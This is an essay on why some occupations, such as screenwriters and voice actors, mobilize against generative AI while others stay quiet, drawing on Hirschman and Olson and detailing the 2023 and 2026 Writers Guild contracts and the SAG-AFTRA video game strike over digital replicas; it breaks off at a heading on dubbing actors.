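# Why Some Occupations Mobilize Against Generative AI and Others Stay Quiet

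## Five occupations, five explanations, and what counts as mobilizing

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or computer code on request, after learning patterns from large amounts of existing work. It became a mass product in late 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and it soon reached occupations that earlier automation had mostly left alone. Their members have reacted very differently. American film and television writers struck in 2023 and, as *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) recounts, made generative AI a central issue in their bargaining. Voice actors have since struck too, illustrators have protested and sued, and musicians have campaigned for consent and payment. Programmers had similar tools in 2023 but mostly adopted them, and began to organize in numbers only in 2026.

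Economists measure an occupation's exposure to generative AI as the share of its tasks that the technology can do or greatly speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Exposure alone does not explain which occupations protest. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), which deals with European workplaces, names software engineers and data scientists as examples of highly exposed occupations, so programmers would have led the protests if exposure were the only cause. Exposure does not determine who uses the tools either, since adoption rates vary widely among occupations with similar exposure.

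### Grievance, refusal and mobilization

A grievance is a worker's belief that AI has wronged them or soon will. Some workers object that developers took their work as training data, the text, images, recordings or code from which a generative model learns. Others object to competition from AI when clients accept its output in place of theirs. A complaint particular to performers is the digital replica, a synthetic copy of a specific person's voice or likeness. An employee may object only to a manager's order that everyone use AI.

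Grievances like these can last for years without consequence. Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025), in *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, interviewed 20 artists, writers and programmers. One software engineer said staff could not really forbid the company to train AI on their code, because the company could do whatever it liked with the code.

Refusal is an individual's decision not to use AI tools, or not to work with clients who do. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, surveyed 378 professional visual artists and found that 85 percent never used generative AI in their work. One illustrator had dropped Adobe's software entirely for fear that a client's work would end up in a training set. Another had clients who came partly because the illustrator avoided AI. However strongly felt, these are private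 business decisions, and they become mobilization only when somebody organizes them. Few of these artists had an organization to do that, since 38 percent worked in an industry with organized labor and only 12 percent were members.

Mobilization is collective, public action by members of an occupation to change how AI is used in their work. This definition excludes much of what people loosely call resistance. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, describe local opposition to data centers, students booing mentions of AI at graduation ceremonies, and vandalism at a research institute in Montréal. None of these involves members of an occupation trying to change their own work. The definition also excludes lawsuits by publishers or record companies, even when writers or musicians created the works at issue.

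What remains takes five main forms, some of them open only to workers with a union, an organization that deals with employers on its members' behalf. In collective bargaining, a union negotiates one contract with employers for all the workers it covers. Union coverage is the share of an occupation whose terms are set by such a contract, whether or not the individual worker has joined the union. A union's contract demand on AI is a proposal it brings to those talks. If the talks go badly, the union may hold a strike authorization, a vote in which members empower their leaders to call a strike, or work stoppage. The vote is a threat, and many disputes end without a strike.

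Much creative work happens outside this system. Independent contractors are self-employed workers who sell their work by the job, and in the United States they generally have no legal right to bargain collectively. They can still campaign for a law or sue, often with a few named plaintiffs representing a much larger class. They can also stage a platform protest, a coordinated action by users against a website that hosts their work, such as mass posting, deletion, departure or a moderators' strike.

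Protesters' aims vary as much as their forms of protest. Some want a ban, while others want consent and payment for the use of their work, job protection, or a say in how employers deploy the tools. Luccioni and LaCroix complain that the target of "anti-AI" protest is often unclear, with posters showing anything from killer robots to figures for chatbots' water use. Occupational demands are usually clearer, and many are for conditions on AI's use rather than a ban. Nearly all the people Kyi and colleagues interviewed wanted developers to ask before training on their work, and all wanted payment, though many employees thought their salary covered it while they stayed in the job. Even the contract that followed the 2023 writers' strike protected writers' credit and work without forbidding them to use AI by choice.

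People who use AI every day can still join a campaign for payment, and some who refuse to use it may never join any campaign. High adoption in an occupation is therefore weak evidence that its members are content.

Unions bargain over many demands at once, so a strike over pay and AI together does not show that members would have struck over AI alone.

### Exit, voice and the free rider

Two ideas from social theory help explain why grievances so often lead to no action. In a 1970 book, the economist Albert Hirschman argued that when a firm or organization people depend on gets worse, they can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain to whoever is in charge, which he called voice. Loyalty to the organization delays exit, which gives voice time to work. Voice tends to be weak when exit is easy.

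For a worker facing AI, exit can mean a new employer, a new specialty or a new occupation. Its appeal depends on what the worker would leave behind. Hirschman (1980), in an article also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, described a firm that has spent time and money training a specialized supplier. Switching would mean spending both again, so when friction arises the firm has good reason to argue instead. Someone with twenty years in a craft that only a few studios buy is in a similar position. Voice also carries risk, since employees who complain may suffer for it. Exit and voice can also go together, as Hirschman later acknowledged of East Germany in 1989, where people leaving the country spurred others to demonstrate. Artists who quit a website on the same day and announce why are using both.

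The other idea, from Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), is that people in large groups often won't act on an interest they share. Suppose 10,000 freelancers would each gain $1,000 from a rule requiring payment for training data, and a campaign to win the rule costs $2 million, or $200 each. If everyone pays and the campaign succeeds, everyone comes out ahead. But if the odds of winning rise in proportion to the money raised, one person's $200 adds one ten-thousandth to the chance of success, which is worth ten cents to that person. Those who pay nothing also get the $1,000 if the campaign succeeds. So if the freelancers are all rational and self-interested, none of them will pay.

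Olson thought that a small group may act because each member's contribution makes a visible difference, but that a large group will act only under compulsion or if contributors receive a separate benefit that others do not. He therefore thought that unions can rarely survive without some form of compulsory membership, and he noted that a worker who would never pay dues voluntarily may still vote to make everyone pay them. At the end of the book, he listed white-collar workers among the groups that "suffer in silence" because they have no organization.

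Taken strictly, this argument cannot easily explain large protests by unorganized freelancers, which do happen. Sociologists have objected that early participants can draw in others, so a contribution may be worth far more than its proportional share. Hirschman raised a deeper objection in his article. After the American invasion of Cambodia and the shootings at Kent State University in 1970, he saw people for whom protesting had changed from a burden into a reward in itself. He thought this change was most likely where people see a public interest at stake: customers who dislike the taste of a food buy another brand, but they speak up about a health hazard. An occupation that can present AI as a threat to culture, or to the truth of the news, may therefore find it easier to draw a large protest than one whose complaint is about working conditions in private offices.

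### Five explanations and how each could fail

Observers have offered many reasons why occupations have responded differently to AI. Five are specific enough to test if each is worded to rule out some possible outcomes.

Labor market structure covers who buys the work, on what terms, and how easily a worker can find another buyer. If it determines which occupations mobilize, those with plenty of vacancies should stay quiet because their members would rather change jobs than protest, and protest should rise when hiring falls. An occupation that mobilizes while its members still have all the work they want would count against this explanation, as would one that does nothing after its work has collapsed.

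If unionization explains the difference, non-union occupations that suffer equal harm should stay quiet, and within a single occupation only the workers under a union contract should act. Olson's argument would explain this pattern, since a union with dues and staff has already solved the free-rider problem before AI arrives. In a weaker version of the explanation, unions determine only the form of protest, so unionized workers strike while others sue or protest against a platform. Sustained protest in non-union occupations would refute the strong version but not the weaker one.

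A third explanation is that mobilization depends on existing licensing, so people who own and license their work will mobilize and others will stay quiet. Musicians have long had collective licensing, in which a society licenses many members' works at once and shares out the fees. To someone used to that system, AI training looks like one more use that nobody has paid for. Programmers often publish code under an open-source license, which lets anyone reuse it on stated conditions. Many other workers sign their rights over to an employer, and the interviewees in Kyi and colleagues who saw no need for consent were employees of this kind. The explanation fails if workers who own none of their work mobilize just as strongly.

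Craft identity is the degree to which people define themselves by doing the work with their own skill, apart from what it earns. If it explains protest, then protest should follow attachment to the work more closely than income, and people who earn little from the work should still join in. The interviews give this idea some support. Participants were more willing to accept AI training on work they did for an employer than on their personal projects, and one designer did not care about the former but would have been "mad" about the latter. The explanation is circular, however, if the only evidence that artists care deeply about their craft is that they protest. Programmers also take pride in their skill, so the explanation needs some measure of attachment that does not come from the protest itself.

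The last explanation is perceived quality threat, workers' belief that AI output is either good enough to replace theirs or poor but cheap enough to push it out. Together these beliefs cover nearly anything a worried worker could think, so the explanation can be tested only if they are separated. If workers mobilize because they think the output is good enough, protest should begin in each field soon after the models reach a professional standard there, and the workers who rate the output highest should be the most active. If they mobilize because they think it is poor but cheap, protest should be concentrated where buyers care least about quality, and the workers who rate the output lowest should be the most active.

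Comparing five occupations can show that an explanation makes a false prediction, but not how much weight each explanation deserves, partly because the causes tend to occur together.

### Why silence is hard to measure

Strikes, contracts and lawsuits leave records, but a lost client or a quarrel with a manager leaves almost none. This skews the comparison toward the unionization explanation. Workers without a union can seldom strike, so measuring mobilization by strikes alone would make that explanation true by definition. Counting lawsuits and platform protests as well reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

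Press coverage also makes some responses more visible than others. A Hollywood strike has a start date, picket lines and famous faces, whereas a freelancer who loses commissions one at a time gives reporters no event to cover. Ordinary bargaining gets almost as little coverage. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* cites a European study of service-sector unions in which 20 percent already had a collective agreement dealing with AI and 42 percent were discussing or negotiating one. Few of those talks are likely to have made headlines outside their own industry.

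People with strong feelings about a subject are the likeliest to answer surveys about it. Jiang and colleagues found 343 of their 378 artists through online communities, and they warn that a survey presented as a study of AI's effects on the workplace may attract the angriest respondents. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), an interview study of 15 queer artists in the United States, asked for attitudes "positive or negative" in its recruitment notice, but the volunteers were still mostly opponents. Later citations often omit such caveats. Jiang and colleagues reported that 99 percent of their respondents disliked generative AI and 85 percent never used it, but they expressly declined to speak for all professional artists. Luccioni and LaCroix cite the same percentages as evidence of a "massive rejection" of the technology by the artistic community.

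The date of a survey matters as much as its sample. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025) covers five years in which Chinese digital painters moved from skepticism to pragmatic adoption and then to critical reconsideration. A study done only in the middle of that period would have found them content. *How Knowledge Workers Think Generative AI Will (Not) Transform Their Industries* (Woodruff, Shelby and colleagues, 2024) reports on workshops held in July 2023 with 54 people from seven fields, including software development and journalism. Most expected generative AI to do menial work under human review, and people who expect that have little reason to organize.

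This sort of quiet depends on a forecast, and the models have improved a great deal since. Hirschman warns that what looks like apathy is often strong interest combined with the hope that someone else will make the effort. Sometimes people are quiet only because they judge that the danger has not yet arrived. One software engineer interviewed by Kyi and colleagues was fairly comfortable with AI learning from his code because the tools were still weak. He said he would be a lot more reluctant if they ever learned enough from it to threaten his chances of a job elsewhere.

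## Screenwriters: the 2023 strike and the contract of 2026

American film and television writers bargain jointly through two unions, the Writers Guild of America West and the Writers Guild of America East. The studios bargain through the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP). Every few years the two sides renew a contract, the Minimum Basic Agreement, which sets minimum fees, determines how writers earn screen credit, and entitles them to residuals (further payments when a studio reuses their work). The agreement had no article on generative AI until the 2023 strike.

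### How AI became a demand

ChatGPT came out five months before the guild's agreement was due to expire on May 1, 2023. A guild group had been studying AI since 2022, according to LAist's *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry*, and the guild brought a three-part proposal to the talks. Under the proposal, AI could not write or rewrite "literary material," the contract's term for scripts, stories and the other writing it covers. Studios could not use AI output as source material, which normally means an existing work, such as a novel, that a writer adapts into a script. Studios also could not train AI on anything written under the contract.

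In April, while talks continued, members voted on whether to authorize a strike. According to WGA's *Strike Authorization Vote Results* (2023), 9,218 members cast ballots, 78.79 percent of those eligible, and 9,020 (97.85 percent) voted yes. Both percentages were guild records. The vote is weak evidence of members' views on AI, because one ballot covered every demand. The AMPTP also pointed out, in a statement quoted by MPR News (2023), that the guild had announced the vote before the parties exchanged proposals.

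The studios rejected all three parts of the union's AI proposal and offered annual meetings "to discuss advancements in technology," according to a table of demands and offers that the WGA (2023) drew up on May 1, as the contract expired.

Writers went on strike on May 2 and stayed out for 148 days, according to a WGA comparison of offers (2023). The studios moved somewhat on AI over the summer. Their August offer combined a 13 percent raise over three years with a promise that writers "will not be disadvantaged" if AI wrote part of a script, according to Good Morning America's *Writers Guild sharply rebukes latest offer from Hollywood studios*. The guild rejected it. Wording on AI was still a sticking point in the last week of talks, partly because the technology was changing so fast, Fortune (2023) reported. The two sides settled in late September, and members ratified the agreement by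 8,435 votes to 90, according to WGA's *2023 MBA Ratified* (2023).

### Article 72, clause by clause

The memorandum of agreement (WGA, 2023) puts the AI terms in a single new article, Article 72. The article's definition of generative AI covers programs such as ChatGPT and Midjourney but leaves out older kinds of AI, such as those used in visual effects.

The companies agreed that AI is not a person and so cannot be a "writer" under the contract, and that text it produces is not literary material. They accepted that this was also true under every earlier agreement. The guild was more worried about how studios might use AI-generated text than about AI receiving screen credit, which was unlikely.

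The clause on source material applies when a company gives a writer unpublished AI text and tells the writer to build on it. The AI text then has no effect on the writer's fee, credit, or eligibility for separated rights, which the contract reserves for writers of original material and which include payments for sequels. The companies also promised not to get around the clause by publishing AI text first, for example as a short story, and then commissioning an adaptation.

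Writers may use AI if the company consents and they follow its policies. What they write with it counts as their own literary material, with full pay and credit. The consent rule also protects the studios, which may refuse any use of AI that could weaken their copyright in the script. A company cannot require a writer to use a program such as ChatGPT to write, but it can require software that produces no text of its own, such as a plagiarism checker.

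Companies must also tell writers whether any material they give them came from AI or incorporates it, according to the WGA's guidance page, *Artificial Intelligence*. The contract's wording is narrower and applies this duty to AI text that the company instructs the writer to work from. Under either version, the writer depends on the studio to be honest.

The guild did not win on training. The two sides recorded that the law was unsettled and that each reserved its rights, so the guild could still argue that training AI on members' scripts was unlawful. The studios usually own those scripts, which complicates the argument. In May the studios had offered to meet yearly, but the contract provided for meetings at least twice a year, at the guild's request and under confidentiality agreements.

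The contract's main limitation is that studios can still use AI, as Vice reported in *The Hollywood Writers Strike Is Over and Yes Studios Can Use AI*. The guild had asked for bans on AI writing and AI training, but the final text contains neither.

### A studio hands over an AI draft

The contract includes a worked example of what the guild got instead. In it, a studio has software draft a complete screenplay and hires a writer to rewrite it. The studio must tell the writer where the draft came from and pay at least the ordinary minimum for a screenplay, plus a supplement for writers who start with no assigned material. Together these equal the minimum for an original screenplay.

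The minimum for an original screenplay for a high-budget film was $125,023 in May 2025. That is half the earnings cap listed in WGA East's *Screen Compensation Guide*, where caps are twice the minimum. The 1.5 percent raise of May 2026 brings the minimum to about $126,900.

Without the clause, the studio could have called the AI draft assigned material and paid A for a rewrite. The 2026 contract created a minimum of $57,500 for a "page-one" rewrite, in which the writer replaces all or nearly all of an existing script. According to the WGA's summary of the contract, this is higher than the minimum for a standard rewrite. So A could have done much the same work for less than half the pay.

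The clause also affects credit, because it makes A the first writer of the screenplay. If the studio later hires Writer B to rewrite it, B receives a rewrite fee, and the guild considers A's version but not the chatbot's draft when it divides the credit. Without the clause, the software still could not have received a writing credit, but the studio could have presented the chatbot's draft as source material and A as the person who adapted it. A might then have lost the separated rights and part of the credit.

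A smaller credit costs money for years, because residuals go to credited writers. The contract's other example concerns television: software produces a story, and a writer turns it into a script, or teleplay. The writer must get the minimum for both story and teleplay. Under the 2023 rates, the base figure for streaming residuals on a one-hour episode was $30,398 for a writer credited with both and $21,058 for a writer credited with the teleplay alone, or 31 percent less. (Since 2026 a writer with only the teleplay credit gets the full amount if nobody else holds the story credit.)

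These sums are all minimums, so a sought-after writer who already earns several times as much gains little on the fee, though the credit rules still matter. Under Article 72, a studio can still generate as many drafts as it likes, but it cannot save on the writer's minimum fee by hiring someone cheaply to repair them.

### Four more years, and no strike

The guild and the studios reached a tentative agreement on April 4, 2026, after roughly three weeks of talks and almost four weeks before the contract expired, according to the Associated Press' *Screenwriters union and Hollywood studios reach a surprise deal* (2026). The guild's own staff were on strike against it at the time, according to Ulaby's *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union* (2026). On April 24, the WGA (2026) announced that members had ratified the contract by 4,282 votes to 456, or 90.38 percent in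 favor. The contract runs until May 1, 2030. It lasts four years instead of the customary three, though the studios had wanted five, according to Broadcast's *More than 90% of writers' guild vote in favour of new contract*. Screen actors also ratified a four-year contract in June, according to Dalton's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026).

The 2026 contract kept the AI protections of 2023 unchanged and added a clause on training. Under the memorandum from the WGA (2026), a company must notify the guild in writing if it licenses members' scripts for training an AI system, and the guild may then ask for a meeting about the license, "including remuneration, if any." The duty applies only if the company is receiving payment, the buyer is an unaffiliated firm, and the system is a commercial product open to the public that will generate new output. A studio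 that trains a private model on its own scripts does not have to give notice under this clause. The studios did not agree to ask for consent or to pay writers a share.

The guild's main argument for the deal was health insurance. In its summary, the WGA explained that fewer jobs and rising medical costs had strained the union's health fund. In-network costs had grown 13 percent a year since 2019. Writers qualified for coverage by earning $46,759 in a year, but the studios' contributions covered the average cost of a writer's care only if the writer earned nearly $190,000. The new contract is due to bring the fund at least $321 million over four years, $280 million of it new money from the companies. When the guild last sought more for the fund, in 2017, it won an estimated $66 million over three years. In return for the new money, members accepted concessions including higher premiums and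 a higher earnings threshold for coverage. Kilkenny (2026) reported that union negotiators also had to persuade members to accept a longer contract.

Critics thought the union had given in on AI without a fight. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the contract summary "fairly light" on AI, described the licensing rule as only slightly more onerous for studios than before, and predicted that the issue would get harder over the four years. The contract's length strengthens this complaint, because a weak rule on training will stand until 2030 unless the studios agree to change it sooner. Under the 2023 agreement, the guild could renegotiate AI terms after less than three years.

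The criticism is a fair reading of the text but an incomplete judgment of the guild's choices, because a strike against the studios could have achieved little on training. The guild's main opponents on that issue are AI developers, who were not part of the negotiations. In December 2024 the guild wrote to the heads of seven studios and streamers, including Disney and Netflix, urging them to stop what it called AI theft of writers' work. It was asking the companies it bargains against for help because they hold most of the copyrights. The guild has since pursued the matter through bills in Congress and California and through court briefs, some filed jointly with other entertainment unions.

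In 2026, 4,738 members voted, down from 8,525 in 2023. Some of those who didn't vote may have been content with the contract and others resigned to it, but the count doesn't show how many were in each group. A ballot that ends a five-month strike also naturally draws more voters than one that follows three weeks of calm talks.

### Why writers could strike over AI

An expiring contract forces both sides to make decisions by a set date. Under the agreement, either side may give notice that it wants a new contract only between 90 and 60 days before the old one ends, and the existing terms stay in force until that date. In 2023, this window opened about two months after ChatGPT's release. If ChatGPT had come out a year later, the guild would probably have signed a three-year contract in 2023 with little or nothing about generative AI, and would have had to wait until 2026 to negotiate over it.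 The next window opens on January 31, 2030.

The deadline also made the guild act on a forecast. The software engineer in Kyi and colleagues' interviews who was untroubled by weak tools could wait and see. Screenwriters in early 2023 faced weak tools too, but they were about to fix their terms for three years. They went on strike partly over the possibility that studios would use AI to write scripts, and in September 2026 Henerson (2026) reported in the guild's magazine no evidence so far that studios were doing so.

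Screenwriters also had a small number of employers who bargained as a group. The AMPTP represents the nine largest studios, according to TVLine's *Writers Guild Strike Authorization Vote Breaks Records, As 98% Say 'Yes'* (2023), and also negotiates for many other companies. One strike therefore stops work at nearly every important buyer. During the 100-day strike that began in 2007, Hollywood productions shut down and the local economy lost an estimated $2.1 billion, according to MPR News. A joint contract also makes concessions easier for each studio, because its competitors have to accept the same terms.

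The 2007 dispute was about payment for films and shows sold as DVDs and internet downloads, so writers had already struck over money from a new technology. By 2023 they had decades of written rules on who counts as a writer and what a studio owes for reuse. Written By, the guild's magazine, quotes John Rogers, co-chair of the guild's AI committee, tracing the guild's stand on AI to these older ideas of authorship, credit and reuse payment. The guild could therefore make a precise demand, that AI text fall outside existing terms such as "assigned material". This was far easier to bargain over than a general fear of replacement.

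Writers were already angry about streaming. The guild's demands included a minimum number of writers for each series, a guaranteed length of employment, and residuals that rose with a show's audience. These grievances affected members' current income and brought people to the picket lines who might not have come for AI.

### How much of the strike was about AI

The WGA estimated that its proposals on May 1, 2023 were worth about $429 million a year to writers and the studios' offer about $86 million. AI came last in the guild's list of 15 unresolved proposals. The studios had refused to make a counteroffer on seven of the others, including staffing and the audience-based residual. AI is one of 16 headings in the WGA's summary of the contract that ended the strike, and most of the others concern pay, benefits and employment.

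Yet accounts from writers' own organizations differ on how important AI was. Authors Guild's *WGA Agreement Introduces Key Protections for TV and Film Writers Against AI*, from an association of mostly book authors, placed it at the center of the negotiations. In the screenwriters' magazine, Henerson calls it a "factor." Fortune's account helps reconcile the two, since it describes AI as a demand that seemed lesser at first but came to resonate most. Outsiders can understand the threat of a machine taking a writer's job more easily than a dispute over streaming residuals.

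The two sides were $343 million a year apart and seven demands were unanswered, so the writers would very likely have struck in May 2023 even without ChatGPT. They would have been much less likely to strike over AI alone. AI may have lengthened the strike, since its wording was still in dispute in the last week, but other demands were also open when the guild rejected the August offer, so nobody can say by how much. The strike had a clearer effect on the AI terms, as the studios had offered a yearly meeting before it and signed Article 72 afterward.

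The 2026 talks offer a rough check on this judgment. Training remained unresolved, the models were far stronger than in 2023, and the guild itself said the industry had fewer jobs. Yet the studios put money into the health fund and the writers settled early, which suggests that falling demand for labor is not enough to produce protest. The check is imperfect because Article 72 already protected fees and credits, which left less to strike about. A shrinking industry may also make workers more cautious, since a studio that is cutting back on new shows loses less when its writers walk out.

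## Voice actors: the video game strike and the dubbing disputes

Voice cloning can compete with a particular actor by imitating their voice, whereas software that drafts screenplays competes with screenwriters as a group. Cloning software first learns how speech works from recordings of many speakers. It then needs only a short sample to learn what is distinctive about a new speaker's voice and read any text aloud in it.

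Studios usually pay voice actors by the session. A video game actor may come back to record rewritten lines, a trailer, an expansion and a sequel, and earn a fee each time. A voice clone built from the first recordings can do all the later jobs. One performer told Fortune (2024) that studios might stop calling and never say why. Andi Norris, who performs the movements of game characters, told LAist that a voice or a way of moving is much easier to copy than an actor's entire on-camera presence.

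Actors can recognize their own voices in recordings they never made. Consent is therefore a more natural demand for actors than for writers, because there is one person to ask. But a voice clone can also replace actors whose voices were not copied, and requiring consent does not protect them.

### Replicas in the 2023 film and television contract

SAG-AFTRA, the main American union of screen performers, has about 160,000 members, including broadcast journalists, singers and DJs as well as actors. It struck the film and television studios for 118 days in 2023, overlapping with the writers' strike. Pay was a large part of the dispute, as it was for the writers. SAG-AFTRA (2023) valued the resulting contract at more than $1 billion in new pay and benefit funding, and 78.33 percent of voting members approved it.

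The contract set the first detailed rules on digital replicas in film and television. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) distinguishes replicas that a studio makes in connection with an actor's job on a film or show from those it obtains independently. The studio owns a replica made in connection with a job but cannot use it without the actor's consent and, in most cases, further payment, according to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024). The rules cover voices as well as faces.

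The contract also left gaps. A studio could use a replica to translate a performance into another language without asking the actor, and there was no minimum payment for an independently created replica. Video game companies were not part of the deal, since the union negotiates with them separately.

### Who counts as a performer

SAG-AFTRA's video game contract, the Interactive Media Agreement, covers more than 2,500 performers, according to National Law Review's *Game On* (2024). It was due to expire in November 2022, but the union and the companies extended it month by month while they negotiated. On September 24, 2023, members authorized a strike with 98.32 percent in favor. The union went on strike on July 26, 2024, against ten companies, including Activision, Electronic Arts, Take-Two and the game divisions of Disney and Warner Bros.

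The two sides had by then made progress on wages and safety. What divided them was AI, and above all which performers the AI rules would protect. SAG-AFTRA's *Comparison of Union and Employer Proposals on Artificial Intelligence* sets out the union's account of the dispute. The union wanted consent and payment rules to apply to any digital model that could generate a new performance from a performer's work. The companies, as the union described their offer, would apply them only if three conditions held:

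- the new performance was "readily identifiable and attributable" to the performer;
- one performance matched one character;
- the company regarded the person as a performer in the first place.

Each condition would have excluded many people. Game actors often disguise their voices, and Alejandra Reynoso, a voice actor, told the Los Angeles Times' *Striking video game actors hit picket lines over AI* (2024) that audiences love them because they can become so many characters. An actor who growls as a monster might have no claim to a replica of the growl. Studios also combine several people's work into one character. Norris has played a monster, a soldier and every character in a restaurant. Fortune (2024) reported at the start of the strike that, according to a union official, the companies treated some movement work as "data." SAG-AFTRA estimated in a letter to members that the identifiability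 test would leave out most voice work and nearly all movement work.

The companies' spokesperson, Audrey Cooling, replied that they had offered AI protections. According to SAG-AFTRA's *Comparison of Union and Employer Proposals as of May 2, 2025* (2025), the companies also objected that they lose track of individual performances during development, except for voices and the filmed scenes known as cinematics. The objection is plausible because game studios edit and blend movement recordings heavily, but it is also convenient for the companies, which choose what records to keep.

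The union also cared about replicas because a strike works by stopping production, and a studio that can generate a striker's lines can keep going. In 2024 the companies proposed to suspend consent to replicas during a strike only for games that entered production after the union gave notice to end the contract. Under that rule, studios could have kept using a striking actor's replica in every older project.

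### Three hundred and twenty days

During the strike, any studio could hire union performers by signing a separate interim or independent agreement that contained the union's AI terms. SAG-AFTRA announced early in the strike that these agreements covered 80 games, and in a March 2025 letter it gave a number above 160. The agreements let some members keep earning and helped the union answer the claim that its terms were unworkable. They are weaker evidence of workability than the union suggested, because a small studio with no plans to clone performers gives up little by promising to ask them first.

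Before the strike, SAG-AFTRA had also signed an agreement with Replica Studios, a company that sells synthetic voices. The union hoped the deal would help establish terms for voice replicas in games. It was trying to regulate a market in cloned voices rather than prevent one.

The companies looked for ways around the strike. The March letter warned that they were approaching performers who did not normally work in games. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Outlines Remaining Sticking Points Over AI in Video Game Contract* reported that the union accused them in May of threatening, through intermediaries, to move work abroad and recast roles.

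That month Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, added a Darth Vader to the game whose voice came from an AI model of the late James Earl Jones, the character's original voice. Jones had reportedly signed over the rights to his voice, which complicated the argument about consent. On May 19 the union still filed an unfair labor practice charge against Epic's subsidiary Llama Productions with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labor law. Proskauer (2025), a law firm, described the dispute as one about process, because the union alleged that Llama had changed working conditions without notice or bargaining.

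SAG-AFTRA's statement welcomed the right of members and their estates to control their replicas, but the union complained on behalf of the actors who used to imitate Vader in games. Jones's permission was enough to protect Jones, but nobody needed the imitators' permission, so only an organization that bargains for the whole occupation could raise their claim.

The two sides reached a tentative agreement in June 2025, and the union suspended the strike on June 11, according to The A.V. Club's *SAG-AFTRA Members Vote In Favor Of Deal, Video Game Voice Actor* (2025). The strike had lasted 320 days, more than twice as long as the writers' strike. Members ratified the contract on July 9 with 95.04 percent in favor, according to Graphic Policy's *SAG-AFTRA Members Approve the 2025 Video Game Agreement* (2025).

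The pay terms suggest that the strike was mainly about AI. The contract raised minimum pay by 15.17 percent at once and by 3 percent in each of the next three Novembers, or 24.17 percent before compounding. The companies' "last and best" offer, made about a month earlier, already included raises of "over 24%," so the last weeks of bargaining seem to have changed little on pay. The writers would probably have struck in 2023 without AI, but it is hard to see what else would have kept game performers out for 320 days.

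### The price of a generated line

Under the new contract, a studio needs a performer's written consent before it uses their digital replica. The performer must sign the consent form separately, and the form must include a reasonably specific description of the use. The studio generally cannot ask for consent to use the replica in other games when it first hires an actor, who might agree just to get the job. However, the actor can consent at that point to its use throughout a named franchise.

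For a cloned voice, the minimum payment is one session fee for every 300 generated lines or part of 300, and a line averages ten words. A studio that generates 1,000 lines for a sequel therefore owes at least four session fees for about 10,000 words that the actor never spoke. Actors whose replicas voice an in-game chatbot that generates dialogue as the player talks get at least 7.5 times the minimum session rate, according to GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA board approves agreement with game companies on AI and new contract*. Within 90 days of a game's release, studios must also report how they used each replica, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*. Without these reports, actors would have little means of checking whether they were paid correctly.

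Actors can suspend consent during a strike, a point on which the companies gave up much of their 2024 position. But chatbot replicas already built into a game keep generating speech, according to Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement Regarding AI Speech Technology* (2025).

The union gave ground on the question that had caused the strike. The rules apply only if the output is "objectively identifiable" as a specific performer. This includes performers identifiable as a character, which helps actors known for a character voice but may still leave out those who supply sounds such as a monster's growl. *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* (2025), by the law firm Davis+Gilbert, notes that the contract does not clearly define "objectively identifiable" and predicts disputes over the phrase.

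Movement performers fared worse. Visual replicas count only when a studio uses them to create scripted cinematic scenes, but most of a game consists of characters running and fighting under the player's control. As partial compensation, performers get an additional payment when a company reuses their visual performances in another game. The union first proposed making this payment mandatory, to protect movement performers from being completely replaced by AI, and later offered to make it optional.

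Studios may also build a replica from material outside the game contract, such as a podcast interview, or by typing an actor's name into a generator. They still need consent, with some exceptions, but the fee is negotiable unless the replica speaks in real time. Davis+Gilbert expects these terms to lead more producers to consider using AI to save money. The contract runs until October 2028.

### Synthetic actors and a small vote

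By the time SAG-AFTRA resumed negotiations with the film studios in 2026, it was also worried about synthetic performers. One of them, an AI-generated "actress" called Tilly Norwood, had caused an uproar the year before. Unlike a replica, which copies a real person who can refuse or charge a fee, a synthetic performer resembles nobody in particular, so the only people with a grievance are the actors who would otherwise have played the part.

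The union was expected to propose a "Tilly Tax," which would require producers who used a synthetic performer to pay the equivalent of an actor's wage into a fund. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, studio sources said the studios would not consider it because their use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. The studios instead agreed that they do not intend to put one in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value," which the contract does not define. A producer must notify the union and bargain. If the producer breaks these commitments, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages that may exceed what an actor would have earned.

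The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, argued that the uncertainty and a delay of about a month would themselves discourage producers. They might deter the producers of a television series on a tight schedule, but they are less likely to deter a studio that plans a synthetic lead years in advance.

Other terms closed the gaps left in 2023, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). Producers must pay at least the day rate for an independently created replica. They will also need consent to dub a performance with an actor's replica, but only for productions that start filming on or after July 1, 2027. On AI training, the actors got the same limited right to notice and discussion as the writers did.

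Members approved the contract in June 2026 with 91.42 percent in favor, but only 19.25 percent returned a ballot, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. Turnout in 2023 was 38.15 percent. The drop could mean that actors had stopped caring about AI, or had given up on the union's ability to stop it.

The actors' vote more likely shrank because there was no strike to end, as happened with the writers' vote in 2026, than because of anger or disillusion. Dalton reported that a walkout by the actors had never seemed likely and that nearly everyone expected ratification. Anger or disillusion should produce "no" votes, but the share of all eligible members voting against the contract fell from about 8 percent in 2023 to less than 2 percent for the new one.

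Turnout in 2026 is poor evidence of actors' views on AI, partly because many SAG-AFTRA members rarely or never work under the film contract. When one of the union's predecessors, the Screen Actors Guild (2005), voted on a video game contract, it mailed ballots mainly to people who had earned money under the previous one, and 42.8 percent came back. The result is old and concerns a much smaller group, but it suggests that people who depend on a contract are more likely to vote on it. The 2026 turnout is even weaker evidence of voice actors' views, because they were a small part of the electorate.

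### Dubbing actors outside the United States

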